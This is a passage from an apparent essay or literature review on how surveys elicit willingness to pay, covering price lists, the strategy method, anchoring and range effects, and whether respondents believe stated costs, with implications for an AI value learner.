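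Some surveys use words instead, asking respondents to mark each cost on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researcher must then decide whether "probably yes" counts as a yes. A more basic question is how well people's stated certainty matches their real uncertainty. Researchers can investigate this by assigning participants a value for an artificial good. The researchers then know the right answers and can make the value either certain or uncertain. Vossler and McKee (2006), in *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*, compared four question formats this way, with both real and hypothetical payments. Vossler and Zawojska list it among several studies that found little difference between formats. But similar values across formats don't show that people who give a 70% chance of paying would pay seven times out of ten.

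### Choosing among options

The sixth design changes other features along with the cost. A respondent might choose between a $20 measure that takes two days to install, a $60 measure that takes two hours, and no measure, and then choose again from a new set of options. After enough sets, researchers can estimate how much weight respondents give to money and how much to delay. The design is useful when experts disagree about more than the price, because the learner can use these weights to estimate preferences about a version that no respondent saw.

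Brent, Gangadharan and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing bias in preference elicitation for environmental public goods*, used this design to interview 981 people in Melbourne and Sydney about local water management. Each person made ten choices, each between the existing arrangement, at no extra cost, and two projects that cost money and improved at least one of five features. Ten choices give some information about an individual, but researchers usually estimate the weights from everyone's answers combined, and they must assume a formula for how the features add up.

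### When does it pay to answer truthfully?

People can misreport their preferences in any of these designs. Economists call a question incentive compatible if a truthful answer is in the respondent's interest whatever other people do. The standard example is a single yes-or-no vote on a policy at a stated cost.

A person voting on a compulsory charge never does worse by voting truthfully than by voting falsely, and sometimes does better. Suppose someone values the safety measure at $40 and the charge is $20. If the other votes already settle the result, this person's vote makes no difference. If the others are evenly split, a yes vote secures the measure and leaves the person $20 better off than a no vote would. At a charge of $60, a deciding yes vote would leave the person $20 worse off.

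This argument works only if the payment is compulsory. If it were voluntary, people could vote yes to make sure the measure was offered and decide later whether to pay. Respondents must also believe that the survey matters, which economists call consequentiality. Brent and colleagues separate this into the belief that the answers may affect whether the policy goes ahead and the belief that the authorities will be able to collect the money if it does. People who think the survey will change nothing have no reason to lie or to think carefully about their answers. If they expect the policy to go ahead but don't expect to be charged, they have a reason to exaggerate what they would pay.

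Whitehead and colleagues describe the single vote as the consensus "gold standard" for these reasons, even though it reveals little about each person. However, respondents may not hold the beliefs that its theoretical advantage depends on. To make respondents more likely to believe they would have to pay, Brent and colleagues gave a random group money before the ten choices. At the end, each person in this group drew a number from one to ten, and the interviewer deducted the cost of the option they had chosen in that set and gave it to a local water project. This made no statistically significant difference across the whole sample, but among low-income respondents, sensitivity to cost rose by 84%. The researchers calculate that ordinary survey answers had overstated this group's willingness to pay by at least 72%.

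People may also consider different things when their answers to a survey have consequences. Zawojska and Krawczyk cite recent research suggesting that respondents who feel responsible for a policy may think about the tax it would impose on everyone else as well as what they want for themselves. A learner advising a government might want to include that judgement, but one trying to find out how much a single household values a safety measure would have to separate it from what the household wants for itself.

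### Incentives when people name a number

Open-ended questions give people more ways to gain by misreporting. Zawojska and Krawczyk explain that people who want a programme may exaggerate if they think the total of the stated amounts will decide whether it goes ahead. If they think their answer will set their own bill, they may understate what the programme is worth to them. People who expect the programme to cost more than it is worth to them may write zero.

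The solution is to describe the cost as uncertain and make clear that respondents' answers won't affect it. In the open-ended version of the tree-planting vote, the cost was drawn at random from a range the students didn't know. A stated amount counted as a yes if it was at least as high as that cost. For a student whose true limit is $4, writing $4 produces the right vote at every possible cost. If they write $6 and the cost is $5, they have voted to pay a dollar more than the trees are worth to them. If they write $2 and the cost is $3, they have voted against a project they wanted. If the student had known the cost was $3, every answer of $3 or more would have had the same effect, and the researchers would have learned very little from the exact figure.

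The price list works in a similar way. One of the 11 costs, picked at random, became the real one, and only the votes at that cost counted. A student therefore had a reason to treat each row as a separate vote that might be binding. In the version with a follow-up question, a random draw decided which of the two votes counted. With the incentives matched like this, the four formats gave statistically indistinguishable values, as Vossler and Zawojska (2020) reported in the published paper, *Behavioral Drivers or Economic Incentives?*

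Field surveys can't usually draw a cost and charge people on the spot. In *Alternative value elicitation formats in contingent valuation*, Vossler and Holladay (2018) nevertheless identified conditions under which open-ended and payment-card questions are incentive compatible. They tested versions based on these conditions in a survey about flood control in New York City. People who were asked a conventional open-ended question were less likely to believe that their answers would affect the outcome, and they stated lower values.

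A value learner could create much the same incentive without a lottery. It would have to convince respondents that it will act on the answer they gave for whichever cost estimate it finally adopts, and that their answers can't influence the estimate. Because the cost really is uncertain, the learner doesn't need to invent a reason for asking about several figures.

None of this helps if the good is imaginary or years away from any decision. Zawojska and Krawczyk tried choice-matching, a different incentive that ties a hypothetical question to a real one. Respondents first divided 1,000 zloty, about €220, between themselves and a foundation that plants forests. They then stated what they would pay for the solar panels. The researchers later drew a few respondents at random and paid out real money. For half of those drawn, they used the respondent's own division. For the other half, they used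 the average division chosen by people who had stated similar amounts for the panels. Respondents who exaggerated their interest in the panels therefore risked having more of the money go to the foundation than they wanted.

Across 195 respondents, the average stated amount was 300 zloty with this incentive and 198 without it. This is consistent with people understating their values in ordinary open-ended questions, though their true values are unknown. The incentive depends on people with similar views about solar panels wanting similar divisions of the money, but among those who received it, the correlation between the two answers was only 0.19. In a separate survey, about half of the respondents expected any positive connection between the two, so the rest would have had little reason to believe that honest answers would earn them more.

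### Making a whole table count for real money

Experimental economists have used tables of conditional answers for decades, in what they call the strategy method. People state what they would do in every situation that might arise, and then learn which situation they are in. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) devised an influential version for studying cooperation in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*. Answers in that version depend on other people's generosity rather than on a cost, but the same procedure would work for a price list.

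Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each player:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

Giving one token costs the giver 0.6 tokens but earns the group 1.6 in total. Players make two decisions without seeing anyone else's. They first name an ordinary contribution, then fill in a 21-row table stating what they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens.

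A four-sided die then selects one player whose table will count, while the other three make their ordinary contributions. In an example from the paper, those three contribute 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. The selected player's table has 5 in the row for 6, so this player contributes 5 tokens, keeps 15, and brings the fund to 23. Each player receives 9.2 tokens from the fund, so the selected player ends up with 24.2. The selected player's own ordinary contribution, 10 tokens, has no effect.

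Nobody knows beforehand whose table will count or which row will apply, so every entry could affect the payoffs. A purely selfish player should write zero in all 21 rows, and 13 of the 44 participants did. Half of the participants gave more as the others gave more. Six had a hump-shaped schedule, in which they roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less. A single question about an average of 5 tokens would not have separated these six from the half who kept giving more.

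However, players have less incentive to answer some rows carefully than others. A row matters only if the others' average matches it, so a player who is sure that nobody will give 20 tokens has little reason to think about the last row. A price list can avoid this by giving every cost the same chance of being selected. But if the learner's future estimate decides which row counts, respondents who consider $20 impossible may fill in that row carelessly.

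Larger groups weaken the incentive further. Only one player's table counts, so yours has a 1 in 4 chance of being used in a group of four and a 1 in 30 chance in a group of thirty. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, point out that the table becomes almost hypothetical as the group grows. They designed a version in which each player has a 50% chance of being paid according to their table, however large the group is.

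The scalable version first works out the contribution that each player's table implies, given the others' ordinary contributions. It then decides separately for each player which of their two decisions counts. In the earlier example, if the fourth player's table counts, that player is paid as before, from a fund of 23 tokens. If the ordinary contribution of 10 counts, it is added to the amounts that the other three players' tables imply. If those are 3, 5 and 6 tokens, the fund for this player's payoff is 24 tokens. Another player's payoff may depend on a fund of a different size, so keeping the incentive constant in this way means that the players no longer share one fund.

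Gächter and Marino Fages compared the two versions in groups of 3 and 9, with 936 participants, and in groups of 3 and 30, with another 1,200. People filled in their tables in much the same way under both. In the first study, about 81% gave more when others gave more, and the mix of behaviour did not differ significantly between the two versions at either group size. Fischbacher and colleagues had already found that participants who completed a hypothetical table after the experiment gave almost the same answers as before, though they may have remembered them. Weak incentives therefore seem to change answers little in this game. The stakes were small and people had no policy to influence, so the results are less reassuring for a survey in which exaggerating might bring someone a benefit or lower their bill.

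### The designs compared

| Design | What the answers describe | Questions per person | When truth is the best answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random cost | The population | 1 | Payment is compulsory and people believe the survey matters | Very little information about each person |
| Price list | Each person, to the nearest listed costs | One per cost, often 5 to 11 | One listed cost, chosen at random, becomes real | The list and its layout can influence answers |
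| Follow-up cost, unannounced | Each person, within a range | 2 | One of the two votes, chosen at random, counts | The first cost can affect the second answer |
| Follow-up cost, range announced | Each person, within a wider range | 1 or 2 | As for an unannounced follow-up | No detail inside the announced range |
| Named switching point | Each person, as a single figure | 1 | The cost is uncertain and answers cannot affect it | Hard to answer, and easy to misstate for advantage |
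| Probability at each cost | Each person's uncertainty, or its spread across the population | One per cost | No standard rule for hypothetical choices | People may misjudge their own uncertainty |
| Options with several features | Mainly the population's weight on each feature | Several, such as 10 | One choice, chosen at random, becomes real; less secure with three or more options | People may pick a second choice they think more likely to win |

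## Does asking about several costs change the answers?

A choice schedule is useful only if the answer beside $60 is the one the person would give if $60 were the only cost they had heard of. The other costs on the list might change that answer, since $60 may seem expensive after $20 and $40 but cheap after $100 and $200. Experimental economists have a similar worry about the strategy method, and they have often compared it with direct response, the ordinary procedure in which people learn which situation they are in and then make one choice.

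### Filling in a table or facing one situation

*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) reviews 29 such comparisons. Sixteen found no difference in behaviour, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. Most of the experiments were games in which players could be generous, selfish or vengeful, so they are an imperfect guide to questions about cost.

In the comparison closest to a cost question, which had no other player, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre asked 63 people whether they would insure their money at each of seven sums they might receive. People then learned the actual sum and could change their answer, but only two did. Brandts and Charness note that people may simply dislike changing their minds. They classed six other comparisons as unemotional. Three of these found no difference and three had mixed results.

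In one of the mixed results, from a game about whether to enter a market, the average number of entrants hardly depended on the method, but individuals differed in how clearly they followed a cutoff. This matters for a value learner because a list of costs could likewise give an accurate schedule for a population but inaccurate ones for the people in it.

Punishment was the clearest source of differences. In all five studies that measured it, people punished or rejected unfair behaviour more often when they faced it than when they filled in a table of planned responses. In one game where punishment was cheap, 42% punished a selfish move under direct response and nobody did under the strategy method. Five studies are not many, though Brandts and Charness put the probability of all five differing in this direction by chance at 1 in 32. A cost survey might miss anger in the same way, since a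 real $100 bill from a distrusted agency could provoke people more than a table row marked $100.

Longer tables did not change the answers more often. Of the 13 comparisons with at most two situations, four showed a clear difference, but none of the 16 with three or more did. This is surprising, because people should find it easier to imagine two situations than twenty. However, three of the four studies that found a difference used games that people played only once, so inexperience may explain the pattern better than table length.

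The wording of a conditional question can matter more than whether it is conditional. Brandts and Charness describe an experiment by Blount and Bazerman in which people could accept or refuse a share of $10. The median smallest acceptable share was $5.00 when people named it directly and $2.50 when they judged a series of specific offers. A value learner that asked directly for a switching point could therefore get a very different figure from one that asked about a list of specific costs.

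### When one answer changes how another feels

In theory, the strategy method and direct response produce the same choices if people care only about the outcomes. The answer at $60 then matters only if the cost turns out to be $60. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, argue that this equivalence fails when a choice in one situation affects how people feel about their choices in others.

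Suppose a parent would pay up to $40 for a safety measure but hates putting a price on a child's safety. If the only cost is $60, the parent refuses and says it is unaffordable. A list with rows for $20 and $60 is more uncomfortable, because a yes followed by a no shows that the parent has a limit, even if the cost turns out to be $20. Suppose avoiding that discomfort is worth $2 to the parent, who thinks the $60 row will count with probability p. A false yes at $60 has an expected loss of $20 × p, so the parent will write yes whenever p is below 10%. The answer at $60 then depends on how likely the parent thinks that cost is, although the list was supposed to keep such beliefs from affecting the answers.

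Chen and Schonger tested for such differences in the ultimatum game, in which a responder accepts or rejects a proposed split. In their online version, with 78 responders and 50 cents to split, responders who saw the actual offer accepted 22 percentage points more often than those who filled in a table, after adjustment for the size of the offer. In a laboratory version with 418 participants, the gap was 18 points, and it grew to 27 when the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject" instead of "proposer" and "respondent". The gap was 20 points in the meta-analysis in their web appendix, for which they found 63 experiments in 31 papers. In a trust game, where one player sends money and the other can return some, people returned three times as much when they responded to the actual amount sent.

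These effects are large, but part of the laboratory gap could come from the way it was calculated. The calculation compares responses to the offers that proposers actually made with responses to every possible offer. It adjusts for the difference in offers with a straight line, which fits badly if people accept everything above some minimum and reject everything below it. The online experiment avoids this problem but is small, and the additional nine points from the change in wording are only marginally significant.

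The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because direct response made people more accepting here but more likely to reject unfair offers in the studies that Brandts and Charness reviewed. Both results could be true if people who face a single offer react more strongly to its size. In Chen and Schonger's laboratory they were more than twice as sensitive to it, but online the relationship was reversed. This matters for cost questions because w, the weight on each dollar, is supposed to measure sensitivity to the stated cost. A method that weakened people's reactions to cost would make them appear to care less about money than they do.

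A much larger experiment, reported in *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), found little sign that the way of asking changed the answers. More than 8,000 online participants played two simple games with neutral wording. One was a small ultimatum game, and in the other the second player decided whether to cooperate after the first had chosen. The researchers also varied participants' expectations by telling them about earlier experiments in which most players had been selfish or most had been generous.

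In *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, Chen and Roel (2019) had registered two conjectures about how expectations might affect the tables. People may struggle to consider one situation at a time, so a player who expects selfishness responds grudgingly even in the row for a generous move. Or they may try to look good at little expense in the rows they consider unlikely, as the parent does at $60. The conjectures predict opposite changes in behaviour.

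In the completed experiment, the strategy method did not appear to change how readily people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. It did make them less likely to reward a selfish move or reject a fair offer, which the researchers interpret as fewer mistakes. Seeing $20 beside $60 might similarly improve people's answers by helping them notice how the questions differ. But each player in the experiment considered only two situations, and neither involved a series of prices.

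### A second cost after the first

When people are asked about several prices in a row, they can compare each with the one before, a problem these games mostly avoid. Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions*, surveyed 1,299 Poles about a hypothetical drug against cardiovascular disease. Respondents first made 12 choices between versions of the drug. They were then asked whether they would pay 200, 400 or 600 zloty a year, chosen at random, for a version that would prevent one death per 1,000 people over ten years. Those who said yes were then asked about twice that cost, and those who said no were asked about half.

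If the order made no difference, the same share of people would accept 400 zloty whether it came first or followed 200. The reported answers show otherwise:

| Annual cost | Share accepting it as the first cost | Share accepting it as the second cost |
|---|---|---|
| 400 zloty | 44.5% | 34.8%, after 200 zloty |
| 200 zloty | 56.8% | 58.2%, after 400 zloty |

The last column assumes that people who refused 200 zloty would also refuse 400, and that people who accepted 400 would also accept 200. Raising the price lowered acceptance by almost ten percentage points, more than chance would easily explain in groups of 423 and 488 people. Lowering it made hardly any difference. Zawadzki and colleagues report no strong evidence of anchoring in their survey, but they mainly examined whether the costs in the 12 earlier choices affected these answers.

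The first figure people are given can also affect the amount they name later. In Burone and Leitner's *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay* (2025), Spanish respondents chose between their present life and one with perfect health but less money to spend. The first reduction in spending was 12.5%, 25% or 50%, assigned at random. A second question adjusted the reduction based on the answer, and a third asked for the exact reduction at which they would switch.

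Burone and Leitner estimate that increasing the first figure by €100 would raise the amount people later named by roughly €29 to €43, depending on the statistical model. They could not distinguish the effect of the second figure from zero. The first figure's influence is worrying because one might expect people to know how much their own health is worth to them better than they know the value of a distant forest. Respondents with more education, and those who said they could imagine the scenarios, were less influenced by high first figures.

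In each group, between 28% and 35% of respondents also contradicted themselves by naming an amount outside the limits set by their yes-or-no answers. For example, a person might accept a 25% reduction, refuse a 50% reduction and then say they would give up as much as 60%. Respondents could correct such answers, but a learner that asked only the yes-or-no questions would not have detected the contradiction.

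### The range of costs on offer

Researchers have mostly studied the effect of the range in choice experiments, where people choose among options that differ in cost and other features. Glenk, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting cost vector effects in discrete choice experiments*, found seven earlier studies that gave different groups different sets of costs. Higher costs tended to produce higher willingness to pay, though the results varied:

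| Study | Change in the costs shown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mørkbak and colleagues, a consumer good | Highest price raised from 80 to 120 kroner, others unchanged | Willingness to pay up by as much as 68% |
| Carlsson and Martinsson, Swedish power cuts | 200 kronor added to every cost | Significantly higher willingness to pay |
| Hanley and colleagues, river quality | Costs cut to a third | Estimated benefits 45% lower, but the difference in willingness to pay was not significant |
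| Kragt, Australian land management | Every cost raised by 50 to 67% | Significantly higher for only one feature |
| Su and colleagues, rice | Prices doubled | Significantly higher willingness to pay |

The rice study used real payments, so the problem isn't confined to hypothetical questions. Glenk and colleagues then ran their own test with 1,795 people in Scotland, who chose among plans for restoring peatland. The lowest annual cost was always £10, but the highest was £150, £250 or £400. Higher costs again made people willing to pay more, once the researchers accounted for those who seemed to follow a simple rule instead of weighing costs against benefits. The range also affected how many people used such rules.

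The Polish drug survey varied the range more widely. One group saw annual costs of 50 to 300 zloty in the 12 choices, another saw 100 to 600, and a third saw 200 to 1,200. Zawadzki and colleagues converted the choices into the value of a statistical life, the total that a population would pay to prevent one expected death. For the smaller of the two improvements, the estimates were 1.02 million zloty with the low costs, 0.91 million with the medium costs and 1.13 million with the high costs. The largest gap is about 25%, and none of the differences is statistically significant.

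A gap of 25% is modest when one set of costs is four times as high as another. But the estimates are imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for the medium-cost group runs from 0.58 to 1.30 million zloty, so the effect could still be large enough to change a policy. Zawadzki and colleagues also showed half of each group all the possible costs beforehand, which made no significant difference to their choices. Whether the first choice included the highest or lowest cost didn't matter either. In the Sicilian study of admission tickets, advance knowledge made answers more consistent, but there the people without it faced an unexpected second price.

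### Why earlier figures matter

Anchoring is the tendency to judge a quantity by a number already in mind, even an irrelevant one. Burone and Leitner describe an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, who asked people whether they would buy a product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. People then said how much they would pay, and the digits influenced their answers.

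Anchoring makes sense if people have only a range of acceptable values in mind. Someone might regard anything from $30 to $70 as reasonable for a safety measure and settle near whichever end the survey brings to mind. Their later answers can still be orderly, with fewer yeses as the price rises and higher offers for a better measure, even though the starting point was arbitrary. Glenk and colleagues use the established term for this pattern, coherent arbitrariness.

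In Kragt's study, people seemed to respond more to a cost's position in the list than to its absolute size. Suppose someone accepts the two cheapest of four options whatever they cost. If the costs were $20, $40, $60 and $100, they would switch from accepting to refusing between $40 and $60. If the researcher doubled every cost, they would switch between $80 and $120.

People may take a stated cost of $60 as a sign not only of quality but also that $60 is a normal price. Glenk and colleagues cite evidence that anchors work only when people find them plausible as prices. If so, adding an absurdly high cost to a list would do less harm than adding one that is merely too high.

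Respondents may bargain, mainly when a second cost comes as a surprise. They may refuse an increase, or refuse a reduction in the hope of a larger one. Respondents who want to look consistent may instead repeat their first answer, whether yes or no. For example, someone who said yes at $40 may see themselves as a supporter of the measure and say yes again at $60.

These explanations predict different errors when $40 comes first. The table compares answers to the second cost with answers from people who see that cost first.

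| Explanation | If the second cost is $60 | If the second cost is $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on $40 | Fewer people accept | More people accept |
| Bargaining | Fewer people accept | Fewer people accept |
| Cost as a signal of quality | More people accept | Fewer people accept |
| Wish to look consistent | More people accept | Fewer people accept |

In the Polish survey, fewer people accepted an increase, which fits anchoring or bargaining. A reduction had no effect, which fits neither on its own, but the two could have cancelled each other out. Cost as a signal could also work the other way if people took a high price as evidence of waste. The survey results don't distinguish between these possibilities, so a value learner would be unwise to correct every order effect as if it were anchoring.

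Some range effects occur even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80% of people would pay a maximum of $40, and the other 20% say yes to every cost on the list, perhaps to show support. If the highest cost is $100 and the researcher credits those people with $100 each, average willingness to pay is $52. Raising the highest cost to $200 raises the average to $72, an increase of 38%. The remedy is to find out why people accept the highest cost.

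### Do later answers get worse or better?

Armstrong's *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) gives the example of an AI that has to find out how much a person would pay for a small violin. In theory, it could ask the question in countless hypothetical situations, each unaffected by the others. The answers might average 5.5 but vary with the time of day and with whether the violin was described as "handmade". The AI could then ask which of these influences the person would endorse. In practice, Armstrong argues, it could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and further answers became "tainted".

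A reader named tailcalled reasonably asked whether the original answer might be the distorted one, since people's opinions usually become more valid as they think longer. A person's first response to $60 may reflect mostly surprise, and by the fourth cost they may have worked out what they could afford and what the measure would do for them. The drop in apparent mistakes in the large online experiment is consistent with this. Brandts and Charness also found that the two methods' results differed less often in repeated games than in games people played once.

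But more thought does not necessarily remove an anchor. In Burone and Leitner's survey, the exact amount was the last of three answers, and the first figure still affected it. Respondents had thought about the trade-off for longer by then, but with that figure in mind. Whether a later answer is better depends on what the person has learned in between. A list of prices gives them more numbers to compare but no new information about the measure.

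Armstrong suggests that an AI could learn how time of day or a word such as "handmade" affects many valuations, then use the pattern to interpret a single answer. Burone and Leitner similarly try to estimate what each respondent would have said after a different first cost. They acknowledge that people may have no true willingness to pay independent of how the question is put. In that case, a correction can make two people's answers comparable without revealing what either really wanted.

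A list of costs can therefore anchor people much as a single corrected figure does. In the dispute over whether the safety measure costs $20 or $60, a researcher who believes the lower estimate might list costs from $5 to $40, and one who believes the higher might list costs from $20 to $200. Both would be suggesting a reasonable price to respondents without telling them what the measure costs. A value learner trained on the resulting schedules could reflect the researcher's opinion without any record of it.

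Researchers can at least measure this influence. Glenk and colleagues recommend testing whether results change with the range of costs. For a simple list, this means giving two random groups different ranges that share some costs. If both lists include $40 and 60% accept it on one but 45% on the other, the rest of the list has changed the acceptance rate by 15 points. Researchers can also ask about the costs one at a time, in random order, without showing the list beforehand. Earlier costs then can't affect each person's first answer, and the first answers together form a schedule for the population. Comparing them with later answers at the same costs shows how much the earlier questions affected responses, but not which answers the learner should prefer.

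## Do respondents believe the costs they are told to assume?

Asking about costs in random order can't show whether respondents believe any of them. A person asked to assume that a safety measure costs $60 may expect it to cost $90 and answer on that basis.

Hwang (2024), in *Subjective perceptions about benefit and cost levels in contingent valuation*, measured how often respondents believed the stated cost. In 2020, 1,243 people in Florida answered an online survey about restoring roughly 15,000 acres of wetlands in Tampa Bay. Each saw one cost, drawn at random from five between $50 and $1,200, as a single payment added to their federal tax return. Hwang excluded 186 people who preferred not to vote, which left 1,057 votes. Hwang also asked people what they had thought about the cost while voting. Only 36.6% thought they would pay the stated amount. Another 25.7% expected to pay less, 15.4%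 expected to pay more, and 22.2% didn't know.

| Stated cost | Voted yes | Expected to pay that amount | Expected less | Expected more | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 88% | 49% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| $300 | 73% | 35% | 26% | 16% | 23% |
| $650 | 70% | 33% | 27% | 16% | 23% |
| $950 | 75% | 34% | 28% | 13% | 25% |
| $1,200 | 72% | 31% | 28% | 17% | 25% |

Respondents doubted the benefit too. Half believed the project would restore the promised area, while 31% expected it to restore less. Only 27.4% accepted both the stated cost and benefit, so nearly three quarters either had a different project in mind from the one described or weren't sure what they were voting on.

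An earlier survey found more trust in the stated cost, though still not much. Champ, Flores and colleagues (2002) asked about buying land near Boulder, Colorado, to keep it as open space, and varied how people would pay. Flores and Strong (2004), in *Stated Preference Analysis of Public Goods*, reprint the results:

| How people would pay | Expected the stated amount | Expected more | Expected less |
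|---|---|---|---|
| Individual donation | 37% | 50% | 13% |
| Donation, if enough other households agreed | 52% | 40% | 8% |
| One-time tax, after a referendum | 58% | 38% | 4% |

(Hwang's summary of the first row gives 37% for "less", which would bring the total to 124%.) The Boulder results include no "don't know" answers. Excluding them from the Florida results raises acceptance there to 47%, which accounts for part of the gap between the two surveys. Most doubters in Boulder expected to pay more, whereas in Florida, where the stated costs ranged up to $1,200, more of them expected to pay less.

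Respondents find high costs harder to believe. Börger, Abate and colleagues (2020), in *Payment and policy consequentiality in dichotomous choice contingent valuation*, analysed the answers of 552 Norwegians to a proposed tax for reducing plastic pollution around Svalbard. Each person saw one annual amount between 500 and 7,000 kroner. 38% agreed that they would be charged that amount if the initiative went ahead, 15% disagreed and 47% neither agreed nor disagreed. People who saw higher amounts were less likely to believe them, and this must be due to the amounts themselves, because the researchers had assigned them at random. Their statistical model implies that the share who didn't reject the figure falls from roughly 90% at the lowest tax to 75% at the highest. This is a problem because researchers need high costs to find the most that people who value the good highly would pay.

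### How disbelief changes a choice schedule

Flores and Strong offer a simple account of what people do with a cost they only half believe. Respondents start with their own estimate, treat the stated cost as a piece of evidence, and end up somewhere between the two. If k is their own estimate, c the stated cost and t the trust they place in it, from 0 to 1, then

expected cost = tc + (1 − t)k

The model derives t = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of the person's own estimate and σ² is the variance of the error they attribute to the stated cost. People therefore trust the stated cost more when they are unsure of their own estimate and less when they think the stated cost is unreliable. If the two variances are equal, t is one half.

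The person says yes when their willingness to pay, v, is higher than the cost they expect. Their answer therefore changes at a stated cost of

c* = (v − (1 − t)k) / t

The table applies this to three people who would each pay exactly $50 for the safety measure and who give the stated cost half the weight.

| Own estimate | Expected cost if told $20 | Expected cost if told $50 | Expected cost if told $80 | Apparent switching point |
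|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $50 | $65 | $80 | $20 |
| $50 | $35 | $50 | $65 | $50 |
| $20 | $20 | $35 | $50 | $80 |

A value learner that took these switching points at face value would estimate that the third person values the measure four times as much as the first. The errors cancel here because the three estimates average $50, but they wouldn't if most people overestimated the cost. Even when the errors cancel, the learner attributes to people's values a difference that comes only from their beliefs about the cost.

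Someone who fully trusts the stated cost (t = 1) answers as the researcher intends, and someone with no trust in it (t = 0) gives the same answer at every stated cost. A person with no trust who thinks the measure is worth more than it will really cost says yes at both $20 and $500, and one who thinks it is worth less says no at both. These answers are sensible in this model because a yes makes the project more likely to go ahead at whatever it turns out to cost, so a person who expects to pay $50 has no reason to vote as if the cost were $20. Economists call these patterns yea-saying and nay-saying, and often attribute them to a wish to please or protest.

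Some answers are still informative when respondents don't believe the stated cost. Suppose a person hears $20 but expects $50. If they say yes, they value the measure at more than $50, so the learner is right to infer that they would pay $20. If they say no, they might still have paid $40, so the learner would be wrong to infer a limit below $20. When someone expects less than the stated cost, the learner can rely on a no but not on a yes. A learner given only the direction of a person's doubt can therefore still use about half of the possible answers.

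Flores and Strong acknowledge that their model is purely theoretical. It assumes that people are risk-neutral and see the vote as the only chance to get the project. The published version, *Cost credibility and the stated preference analysis of public goods* (2007), appeared long before anyone tested its predictions about cost on real votes.

### What happened in Florida

Hwang tested this, and the results only partly fit the model. In the main statistical analysis, people who accepted the stated cost were willing to pay $5,719 on average. Those who expected to pay more were willing to pay less, $1,762, as the model predicts, and those who didn't know were willing to pay $1,859. But those who expected to pay less were willing to pay only $3,307, when they should have been the most eager to vote yes.

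Beliefs about the benefit widened the gap. People who accepted both the stated cost and the stated benefit had an estimated willingness to pay of $6,109. The estimate for those who expected a higher cost and a smaller benefit was $1,128, which is 82% lower. The paper's abstract also gives a change of +61%, but this appears to be a mistake, since the underlying estimate of $3,697 is 61% of $6,109, or 39% lower. No departure from the stated cost or benefit raised willingness to pay in the main analysis.

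Hwang suggests that people who find a cost incredible vote no whichever way they think it is wrong. Two patterns in the data support this. Among people who accepted the cost, 18% expected the project to restore less wetland than promised, but the share was 46% among those who expected to pay less and 48% among those who expected to pay more. Doubts about the cost, in either direction, seem to have been part of a wider distrust of the project. (Hwang's analysis does allow for beliefs about the benefit, but only roughly, since "less than promised" could mean 14,000 acres or none.)

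The other pattern is in the "expected more" column of the first table. A person whose own estimate is $600 should expect to pay more than a stated $300 and less than a stated $950, so the share expecting more should shrink as the stated cost rises. It was 16% at $50 and 17% at $1,200. The groups are small, with 26 to 35 people at each cost, but the respondents who expected more seem to assume that public projects always cost more than advertised, rather than comparing the stated cost with their own estimate. Someone who adds 25% to any official figure and would pay at most $50 switches at a stated $40, whatever they originally thought the project would cost.

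The dollar amounts are less reliable than the ranking. Support hardly changed between $300 and $1,200, so the estimated effect of each dollar is tiny and estimated willingness to pay is far above any cost respondents saw. A more conservative method that doesn't extrapolate gives $1,067 for people who accepted the cost, $664 for those who expected more, $229 for those who expected less and $177 for those who didn't know. People who accepted the cost still rank first, but the order of the other groups changes.

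Complete disbelief would produce flat support of this kind, but so would a misunderstanding. Hwang points out that some respondents may have read "added to your tax return" as a larger refund, which would make a yes vote profitable. The main analysis also assumes every group was equally sensitive to cost, so it can't show whether people who believed the figures responded to them more. That comparison would be the most direct test of Flores and Strong's model.

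### Rejecting the question or editing it

*Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research* (Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson, 2009) distinguishes two ways respondents react to a description they don't believe. In scenario rejection, they dismiss the whole question. In scenario adjustment, they replace the part they doubt and answer the revised question without saying so. For example, a respondent who doesn't believe a safety measure would cost $60 might reject the scenario and tick "no", or might assume a cost of about $90 and decide on that basis. The learner can correct the adjusted answer if it obtains the $90 figure, but a rejection contains almost no information about what the person would pay.

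When respondents reject a survey's scenario, the effect on estimated willingness to pay can be large. Groothuis and Whitehead (2008), in *The Provision Point Mechanism and Scenario Rejection in Contingent Valuation*, studied surveys about two programmes that would go ahead only if enough people paid. A monthly fee for cleaner electricity in North Carolina needed 10% of the state's customers to pay, and a fund to protect marshes in Michigan needed 1% of households. About three quarters of the North Carolina sample thought the target was likely to be met, but only 48% of the Michigan sample did. Median willingness to pay for the marshes was $25 overall. The estimated median would have been $58 if everyone had expected the target to be met and $11 if nobody had.

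These beliefs were about other people's donations, not the respondent's own bill, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The calculation also assumes that the doubters would have answered like the believers if they had believed. That is a strong assumption, because people who care little about marshes may also find it hard to imagine others paying for them.

Respondents who adjust a stated assumption are not always making a mistake. Cameron and colleagues give the example of a man whose relatives developed heart disease at 50 and whose questionnaire tells him to expect it at 70. He has good reason to answer as if he will develop it earlier. Similarly, a homeowner told to assume an installation cost of $60 may know that the old wiring will add $30. If $60 means the contractor's standard price, the homeowner's $90 is better information than the learner has. But if $60 means the whole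 bill, the homeowner has answered a different question, so the survey should specify which it means.

### Beliefs or excuses?

Most of the evidence so far comes from asking people, after they had answered, what they had believed. A respondent who has just refused to pay for wetlands may look for a respectable reason and decide that the official cost was too low. Hwang asked about people's opinion "when you were voting", but they may not remember it accurately.

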